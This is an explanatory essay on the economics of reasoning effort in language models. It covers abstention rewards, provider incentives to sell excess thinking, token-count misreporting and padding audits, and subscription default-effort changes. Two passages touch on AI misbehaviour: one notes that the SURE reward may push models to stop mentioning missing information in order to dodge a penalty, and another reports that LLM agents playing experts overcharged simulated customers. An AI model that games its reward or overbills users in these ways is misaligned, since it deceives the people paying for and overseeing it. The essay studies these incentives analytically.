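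DeepSeek trained the model on a limited set of levels but says values in between also work. Its public service, launched in September 2026, offers three settings, including "high" at 75 and "low" at 50.

*E1* also trains a model to follow a relative level of effort, because a user who sets an exact number of tokens has to know in advance how hard the problem is. At maximum effort, the model's trace length adapts to the problem's difficulty.

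### Does shorter reasoning improve abstention?

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* tests a penalty aimed at one kind of waste. In the original models, at most about the first quarter of a trace was enough to identify the missing information in an unanswerable question, but the models kept writing. The new reward, called SURE, is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

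where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the first one that mentions missing information. Accuracy is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. If no sentence mentions missing information, the penalty is zero.

The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with a reward for accuracy minus a flat penalty of 0.1 points per thousand tokens above a minimum length. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained, rose by 0.175 on average.

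The paper gives this figure for the three rewards together, and the details suggest that efficiency wasn't the main cause. The last column of the table covers only the 4-billion-parameter models and leaves out questions that were subjective or had a false premise.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
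| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – | 0.69 |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy minus flat penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 | 0.77 |

The accuracy-only reward hardly shortened the traces, yet recall rose at least as much as with the other two rewards. The most likely explanation is that all three rewards gave credit for correct abstentions and the training data contained many questions where abstaining was correct. SURE also cut the traces by 44% with little loss of accuracy. The flat penalty cut them much further, to nearly the same length for both kinds of question, and reduced correct answers the most.

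SURE may even have limited recall. If a model writes that an answerable question might lack information and then solves it, SURE penalizes everything after the first such remark. The safest way for the model to avoid this penalty is not to mention missing information at all.

### More right answers or fewer answers?

A model can improve its score under a penalty for errors by getting more answers right or by withholding more wrong ones. Making the model answer every question separates the two effects. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. Training had made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but had barely changed how many questions it could answer correctly.

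Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without retrieved documents, the three-part reward cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. With documents, the three-part reward increased right answers, but the binary reward increased them more. The extra right answers seem to have come from the reward for being right, and the penalty mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions.

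Teaching a model to abstain can also displace learning to solve problems. On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of questions before training, so its groups of responses contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning, it answered every question, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. To get it to abstain, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version was right on 35% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. It scores higher than the first version only if L is above about 3.9.

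*Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a reward that discourages a model from giving up at once. A refusal after a long trace earns a small positive reward, and one after a very short trace receives a small penalty. The boundary starts at the original model's average number of reasoning steps. Length is a poor measure of effort, however, because a model could earn the reward by padding its trace. The reward also penalizes a quick refusal when the question plainly lacks a necessary fact.

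One prompt in the SURE experiments described the task as very important and included an instruction to reason in detail. With this prompt, the trained 4-billion-parameter models wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions after SURE training and 103 more after training with the flat penalty. The researchers interpret the smaller increase as a loss of flexibility, although relative to trace length it was larger than the original models' increase. The models may only have been following the instruction to reason in detail. People in the same study took about 13% longer on questions worth more points, without being told to think harder. A comparable test for a model would raise only the announced penalty for a mistake, then measure how much longer the model thinks and whether its forced answers become more accurate.

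## Does charging by the token sell too much thinking?

Developers can train a model to think less by penalizing long reasoning traces, but a company that charges by the token may earn less if it does so. The company also usually decides how much thinking "low" and "high" effort involve. Whether it sells more thinking than its users need depends on what users can observe and what its rivals offer.

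### When more computation raises profit and lowers value

Artola Velasco and colleagues model this market in *Test-Time Compute Games*. Each provider chooses how much test-time compute to use for a type of task. Users pick the provider whose answers are worth the most to them, net of price. Providers charge more for computation than it costs them, so profit per query rises with the amount they use.

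In the paper's example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, which makes a right answer worth $2. Two providers each have a low and a high setting, and both charge 25% more than their costs.

| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Value to the user after paying | Profit if chosen | User value plus profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
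| 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1's high setting uses 75 cents' worth of extra computation to add 20 percentage points of accuracy, which are worth only 40 cents. This is wasteful overall, but it quadruples provider 1's profit. The user has no reason to switch, because provider 2's best offer is worth only 37.5 cents.

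The paper proves that if providers in such a market take turns switching to settings that raise their own profits, they eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by switching again. When users always take the best offer, the provider that could offer the most value ends up serving everyone. It uses the most computation it can while still leaving users better off than any rival could.

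This result assumes that all users are alike and know the average quality and price of each offer. It also assumes that the provider picks the setting. A user who could choose between provider 1's settings would choose the low one.

The most important assumption is that price follows computation at a fixed markup. Suppose provider 1 could charge any price per answer. With the low setting, it could charge almost $1.025 and still beat provider 2's offer, for a profit of about $0.775. With the high setting, it could charge at most $1.425, for a profit of $0.425, so it would choose the low setting. The waste in the example therefore comes from tying price to computation rather than from seeking profit.

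### How large is the loss?

Artola Velasco and colleagues measured the loss in simulated markets, using list prices for open models and an assumed 25% markup. They calculated the price of anarchy, which is the highest total of user value and profit that the providers' settings could achieve, divided by the total at equilibrium.

In one market, nine small Llama and Qwen models answered school arithmetic problems by picking the best of up to 64 attempts. The price of anarchy was 1.19, meaning the best achievable total was 19% higher than the actual one. In a market of three small reasoning models, the difference was only about 0.6%. The second test was rough because the researchers couldn't control the models' effort, so they grouped responses to each question by length and treated the groups as effort levels. They also discarded responses longer than 2,048 tokens, which may have been the most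 wasteful.

The 19% also depends on how much a right answer is worth. The paper's results correspond to a value of 0.8 cents, with users paying about 0.12 cents per question. However, its text gives a value of $0.008 for each percentage point of accuracy, which would make a right answer worth 80 cents. At that value, the cost of computation and any waste would be trivial by comparison. The simulations include no frontier models and no data on how providers behave.

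### An auction that pays for quality

The paper's remedy is a reverse second-price auction, in which providers compete for a user's task. The user sends a platform some sample questions. Each provider bids a quality, expressed in dollars, and a price, and the platform chooses the bid with the highest net value, which is quality minus price. The winner receives the value of its answers minus the net value of the second-best bid.

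The winner's payment doesn't depend on the price it bids, so it can't gain by bidding above its cost. But the payment rises by a dollar for each extra dollar of quality. The winner therefore adds computation only as long as the improvement is worth more than the computation costs, which is the rule for taking one more step of thinking.

In the example, provider 1 bids its low setting, with answers worth $1.40 at a price of $0.25. Provider 2 bids answers worth $1.00 at a price of $0.50, a net value of $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. The total value returns to $1.15, but the user gets only $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 in the original market. Provider 1's profit rises from $0.25 to $0.65 because its only rival is weak. In the simulations, however, users gained 29% with the ordinary models and 2.8% with the reasoning models.

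The auction requires a platform that can measure quality. In an extended version, the platform checks a sample of delivered answers and bases payment on the result, so providers can't gain by exaggerating. The auction is also vulnerable to collusion, and providers might refuse to take part, since their profits fell by 28% in the simulation with ordinary models.

### Why buyers can't judge how much they needed

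Thinking is a credence good, a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* is a classic survey of such services, cited in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). A driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a programmer can see that a model's code passes its tests, but not whether the model needed 20,000 tokens of thinking or only 2,000.

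A guarantee that the result works doesn't solve this problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a market in which language models played both experts and customers. In one version, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could bill a small problem as a large one. Every customer bought, and every expert overcharged except those the researchers had given a dislike of unequal outcomes. Customers still did better than they would have by not buying.

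Buyers also can't inspect hidden reasoning. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that even a published stopping rule and a complete record of a model's attempts don't prove that every attempt was necessary.

### List prices and actual bills

Buyers can look up a model's price per token, but they can't tell from it how many tokens the model will use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on the same tasks and compared every pair. In the first version, from March 2026, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. The May revision added agent tasks, and the figure rose to 32% of 336 comparisons.

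Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running it on all the tasks in the first version cost 22% more. On one competition problem, both models gave the right answer with similar explanations, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. GPT-5.2's output therefore cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini's about 3.7 cents. When Chen and colleagues left thinking tokens out of the bills, the number of reversals, in which the model with the lower list price costs more to run, fell by 70%.

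Even a buyer who knows a model's average cost per query can't predict the cost of a single query. Thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 across repeated runs of the same query. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that cost also varies widely between questions. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems from AIME 2026 at a median cost of about 10 cents per problem, but the most expensive one cost $1.99. Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to "high" and with no effort setting, which defaults to high according to Anthropic's documentation. Setting it explicitly cost 15% more on average, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

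A model with a high price per token can also produce a low bill. The pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam. The Claude Opus models, which are expensive per token, used about 700 tokens per answer, while Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, which has a low price per token, used more than 10,000.

None of this is evidence of overcharging, because models differ in how they reason and the price-reversal study analyses costs separately from answer quality. But a buyer who compares only list prices may choose the model that costs more to use, so a provider can advertise a low price per token and still charge a large total.

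### Three ways to sell more tokens

A provider can increase a bill in three ways, which leave different evidence:

| Practice | Does the model generate the extra tokens? | Is the count correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Using more computation than is worthwhile | Yes | Yes |
| Padding the output | Yes | Yes |
| Misreporting the count | No | No |

Provider 1 in the example does only the first. Its extra computation improves the answers, though by less than it costs, whereas padding makes a reply longer without making it more useful. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider that later reveals every token can still lengthen a model's reasoning unnecessarily. An audit of the token count would not detect this.

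*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses how providers can misreport the tokens a model generated. The same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider bills for four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The revenue from that word doubles, the cost of generating it stays the same, and the user sees the same word. Economists call this moral hazard, because one party can profit from actions that the other can't observe.

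If providers had to disclose the model's probabilities for each token, some false splits would look suspicious. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a provider doesn't need the longest one, and the paper shows that overcharging could remain profitable.

Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport in this way, because "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it. The paper also proves that a price list removes the incentive only if the price of each token is the sum of the prices of its characters. If a token cost less than its separate characters, a provider could gain by reporting the characters one by one. If it cost more, a provider that had generated the characters separately could gain by reporting the single token.

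Switching from pricing by token to pricing by character doesn't have to reduce a provider's average margin. If tokens average four characters, a price of $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The margin on individual tokens would vary, since a long token costs about as much to generate as a short one. But pricing by character doesn't stop padding or excessive thinking, because both produce more characters. Users also can't count the characters in a hidden trace.

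### What audits can detect

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed a sequential test, like Wald's, to detect providers that misreport how a reply was split into tokens. For each reply, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need for that text. A running score starts at 1 and grows when the provider reports more tokens than expected. The auditor accuses the provider if the score reaches 20. An honest provider's score has an expected value that stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

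In experiments with open models, the test detected misreporting within about 70 replies. It needs a trusted auditor with access to the model's probabilities, which a company may be unwilling to give. It also applies only when the text is unchanged, so it can't detect padding.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *CoIn* (2025) describes a system that lets a third party check a provider's token count using coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The system detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but it depends on the provider's cooperation. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can pass audits that rely on evidence it supplies, and argues for evidence from independent sources. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes that outsiders estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. Such an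 estimate might expose a greatly inflated count, but it can't show whether the real tokens were useful.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that any customer can run to detect padding in visible replies. The customer sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request for a longer reply. An honest service should write much more the second time. A small increase is suspicious because a service that already pads its replies has less room to lengthen them.

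The researchers tried this on four open models that they had altered to pad their replies. The test raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average, across services that padded anywhere from none to all of their replies. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model given a harmless instruction to be helpful. The test requires that users can see every token they pay for, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

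### Do providers act on the incentive?

The same researchers ran their test on 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They caution that this doesn't prove deliberate padding, since they couldn't see how the services were set up.

Six of the seven services that triggered an alarm had exactly the minimum score for one. All seven were selling GPT-5.4 or newer models, while none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini triggered an alarm. The researchers had calibrated the test on other models, so it may partly be detecting how newer models respond to requests for length. But two services selling the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored 3 and 0, which suggests either a difference between the services or a noisy test.

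The paper also cites audits of commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models. The audits found undisclosed model substitutions and bills that were off by as much as 62.8%. This is evidence of misconduct or carelessness among resellers, but it doesn't show that the developers of the leading models use extra thinking to increase customers' bills.

Sun and colleagues found that models use a lot of computation on easy tasks at higher effort settings, but this isn't evidence that developers encourage the extra thinking to raise revenue. A developer that cared only about accuracy would also train its models to check their work too often. To show that revenue was the motive, researchers would need internal documents or a change in behaviour that followed a change in pricing. For example, a provider might use less thinking for the same questions when customers pay a flat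 fee, though it would do so partly to save money on computation.

### What pushes the other way

Competition limits how much a provider can waste. In the example, provider 1's high setting leaves the user with 55 cents of value. If provider 2 could cut the cost of its low setting from 50 cents to below 36 cents, its offer would be worth more than that to the user, and provider 1 would have to return to its low setting.

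In practice, token prices have fallen quickly when rivals appeared. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, after DeepSeek released R1. But a lower price per token doesn't ensure that models use fewer tokens.

Scarce hardware can remove the incentive to sell longer answers. Suppose a machine generates a million tokens an hour, and customers are always waiting. It can give 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens or 100 answers of 10,000 tokens. The provider sells a million tokens at the same profit either way, but the longer answers serve 900 fewer customers. The model of the market uses profit per query, which is the right measure only when the provider has spare capacity and therefore still gains from longer answers.

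Reputation discourages waste to the extent that customers notice it. A large customer can test several models and settings on its own tasks and compare the cost per solved task, which accounts for both price and length. Small customers can rely on published comparisons. Developers do respond to demand for cheaper answers, since they offer low-effort settings and some, like DeepSeek, penalize length in training. A company that wanted only to sell as many tokens as possible would be unlikely to do either.

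### Paying for results

A provider could instead charge only for right answers. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* mentions an earlier proposal to pay for performance, aimed at providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Paying this way would also change how much thinking providers sell. Provider 1's high setting costs it an extra 75 cents and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the high setting is more profitable only if the fee for a right answer is above $3.75. The user wouldn't pay that for an answer worth $2, so provider 1 would choose the low setting.

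A low fee can lead to too little thinking. Suppose another step costs the provider 15 cents and raises accuracy by 10 points, which is worth 20 cents to the user. At a fee of $1 per right answer, the step would bring in only 10 cents, so the provider would skip it. The provider will take every worthwhile step and no others only if the fee equals the full $2 that a right answer is worth to the user. The user can still keep a share through a fixed discount on every question. The auction has this structure, since it pays provider 1 a fee of $2 per right answer, minus 50 cents per question.

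Both sides also need a way to agree on which answers are right. For code, they can often run tests, but a parent who asks about a paracetamol dose may never find out whether the answer was right.

A fee paid only for right answers has the same flaw as binary grading, because the provider never earns anything by abstaining. Correcting this would require the provider to compensate the user for mistakes. With L = 3, the provider would receive $2 for a right answer and pay $6 for a wrong one.

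Extra thinking was wasteful in the original example, where mistakes did no harm, but this penalty makes it worth buying. If provider 1 can't tell which of its answers are wrong, answering at the low setting loses 40 cents per question before the cost of computation, so it would do better to abstain. At the high setting, it earns 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $6 = $1.20 per question, or 20 cents after paying for the computation.

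## Who sets the effort when the price is flat?

Many customers pay a fixed monthly fee, as with ChatGPT Plus, instead of paying for each token. A longer reasoning trace then earns the provider nothing extra but still uses its computers, so the provider gains from providing less reasoning, as long as its customers stay.

### Fees, renewals and computing costs

Let F be the monthly fee, r(x) the probability that a customer renews when the provider sets effort at x, and C(x) the monthly cost of the computation. The provider chooses x to maximise

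**F × r(x) − C(x).**

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and asks 100 questions. The computation costs the provider $1 a month at low effort and $3 at high effort. High effort gives the customer five more right answers, each worth $1, so it is worth the extra $2. But the provider gains only if the chance of renewal rises by more than 10 percentage points. If it rises from 90% to 95%, the provider expects an extra $1 in fees, which doesn't cover the extra $2 of computation, so it keeps effort low.

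The result changes if the provider looks beyond the next renewal. At these rates, a customer stays an average of 10 months at low effort and 20 months at high effort. Total profit per customer is 10 × $19 = $190 at low effort and 20 × $17 = $340 at high effort. A rise of about one percentage point in the renewal rate would be enough to make high effort more profitable.

Fear of losing customers can correct a provider's incentive to reduce effort, but only if customers notice the missing answers and can switch to another provider. Customers notice a delay more easily than a small drop in accuracy, so the renewal rate could even rise when effort falls.

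Many subscriptions also have a usage limit, which makes tokens scarce for the customer too. The best default effort then depends on how many tasks the customer has. Suppose a weekly limit allows 200 coding tasks at low effort, with a 70% success rate, or 50 at high effort, with an 85% success rate. A customer with 200 tasks completes 140 at low effort and about 43 at high effort. A customer with 40 tasks completes 28 at low effort and 34 at high effort.

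The limit also changes the provider's incentive, because a customer who always reaches it costs the provider the same at either effort setting. Lower effort saves money only on customers who stay below the limit.

### When a mistake loses the customer

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a seller whose concern for future business gives it a reason to check its answers. The seller buys answers from a language model, checks them, and charges each customer a fixed price per period. Customers can't see how much it checks, but they leave for good after the first wrong answer. With checking effort x, the error rate is

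h(x) = h₀ × e^(−βx),

where h₀ is the error rate without checking and β measures how well checking works. A seller with no future business to lose doesn't check at all. Otherwise, the paper's condition for checking is that its cost is at most

δ × [h₀ − h(x)] × V.

Here V is the profit the seller expects from a continuing customer, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. The price has to include a profit margin even in a competitive market, because a customer who brings in no profit isn't worth keeping.

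For the cheaper of the two language models in the paper's example, h₀ is 20%, β is 0.7, δ is 0.95 and the checking cost is x²/8. Effort levels off at 1.97. The paper reports an error rate below 2% at that level, but its formula gives 5%.

The condition also compares full checking only with none, although a seller can check a little less than it promised. The paper's formula sets the price at 0.87 for an effort of 1.97. At that price, the seller's options include:

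| Checking effort | Error rate | Cost of checking per period | Expected total profit from a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 3.41 |
| 1.15 | 8.9% | 0.17 | 4.84 |
| 1.97 | 5.0% | 0.49 | 3.41 |

The seller does best with an effort of 1.15. The price would have to be almost 2 to make 1.97 the most profitable effort. Customers with low stakes, who gain 1 from a right answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one, wouldn't pay that. The most checking they can get at a price they would accept is about 1.04, which leaves an error rate of about 10%. In this example, reputation roughly halves the number of mistakes.

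Reputation works less well when customers miss mistakes. If they noticed only one mistake in five, the seller's best effort at a price of 0.87 would fall from 1.15 to 0.68, and its error rate would rise from 8.9% to 12.4%.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes' main result, effort and price rise with the share of customers who have a lot to lose, so services for doctors and lawyers should check more. The gap in the condition doesn't reverse this, because the margin that keeps a seller honest is the same for any mix of customers. But the model has one level of effort for everyone, so someone with a serious medical question may get too little checking from a service that most people use for casual questions. The model also leaves out abstaining, which could let a seller avoid a mistake without paying for a check.

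### A lower default in Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in its subscription coding agent, Claude Code, with high effort as the default. On March 4, it lowered the default to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, explains why. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used a disproportionate number of tokens. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks. It also made users' usage limits last longer.

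Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change. Users had said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

Most users stayed on medium, which shows how much the default influences the setting people use. But they didn't necessarily prefer it, since some may not have noticed the setting or known what it did. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Claude Code users could change the setting, but that Pro subscribers using the desktop version of Claude or Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not.

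The lower default doesn't account for all the complaints that spring, because Anthropic found two other faults:

- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also made usage limits run out faster.
- From April 16 to 20, an instruction to keep messages short made Claude worse at coding. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

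A Microsoft research manager quoted by Nolan found Claude Code sloppy even with effort set to the maximum, which a change to the default effort setting can't explain.

Nolan also described widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. A company spokesperson denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic lowered the default to save money, because a lower default also addresses complaints about delays and limits. Anthropic made no such change to its programming interface, where customers pay by the token. That is consistent with the subscription incentive, but Anthropic would also have had good reason to change only the program that seemed to freeze. It may have reversed the change because it feared losing customers or because it had simply misjudged what they wanted.

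### Letting the system choose

A default applies the same setting to every question, easy or hard. OpenAI tried to set effort question by question with GPT-5, which it launched in ChatGPT in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), users no longer needed to choose the right model for each task. A router, a program that assigns each request to a model, sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

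The list doesn't include the stakes. The paracetamol question is short and looks simple, so a router that goes by complexity could easily send it to the fast model.

Many users blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception, Fortune (2025) reported. Some suspected OpenAI of using it to move expensive requests to cheaper models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Over the next year, OpenAI gradually withdrew automatic switching. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

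| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 switches automatically between fast and reasoning models |
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" |
| September 17, 2025 | Paying users can set the thinking time, and the default for Plus drops from "Extended" to "Standard" |
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching ends for Free and Go, the cheapest plans |
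| March 17, 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an option in the settings for paying users |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes |

OpenAI described the December change as a way "to maximize choice". Free users could still select "Thinking" from a menu, but those who didn't now got GPT-5.2 Instant for every question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* calls Instant the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Free users pay no fee, so F in the formula above comes only from advertising, which OpenAI began testing in February 2026, and from the chance that they will subscribe later. That gives OpenAI less reason to use more computation on their questions.

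Even users who choose a setting don't fully control how much thinking they get, because the provider can change what the setting means. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it also shortened "Extended" by mistake, so subscribers who had chosen that setting got less thinking until OpenAI restored it 25 days later.

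By late October 2026, paying ChatGPT users could set effort with a slider, up to a limit set by their plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists "Instant", "Medium" and "High" for Plus subscribers, with "Extra High" and "Pro" only on more expensive plans. Free and Go users have a "Think" button that runs a smaller model. When subscribers on the $200 plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to an older model at medium effort. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think longer automatically when they select "Instant".

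Developers can also build the choice into the model. Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking" with Claude Opus 4.6. Nolan describes it as letting the model set how much reasoning to apply to a task, instead of using a fixed budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, from November 2025, also adjust their thinking time to the task.

A router has to set the effort before any work begins, while an adaptive model can adjust it based on what it finds as it works. The developer still influences how much effort the model uses through training, for example by penalizing long traces, and users can't see how large the penalty was.

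### Prices and limits at busy times

The provider's cost for an extra token also depends on how busy its machines are. DeepSeek's token prices now reflect this. Its *Models & Pricing* page sets peak hours at 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays (9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing). A million output tokens from its V4-Pro model cost $3.96 during those hours and $1.98 at other times.

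The two rates took effect on August 16, 2026. DeepSeek (2026) presented the lower one as a way to make scheduling more flexible, but both were higher than the previous prices. Fortune (2026) reported that the peak rates were more than four times as high, so even the off-peak rates were more than twice as high.

At these prices, 3,000 tokens of thinking cost about 1.2 cents at peak times and 0.6 cents off-peak. If the thinking is worth one cent, a customer should buy it in the evening in Beijing but not in the morning, and could postpone a question that can wait. Doubling the cost of each step also raises the confidence a system needs to justify continuing, as in the earlier example of repeated checks. So the same system could be right to abstain at 10 a.m. and to keep checking at 8 p.m.

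Subscribers pay the same price at every hour, so providers have to ration computation in other ways. Anthropic introduced stricter usage limits during peak hours, according to Nolan. A usage limit lets subscribers who control the effort setting save their tokens for the tasks that matter most to them. Lowering the default effort setting reduces effort on those tasks too, unless the subscriber notices and changes it.
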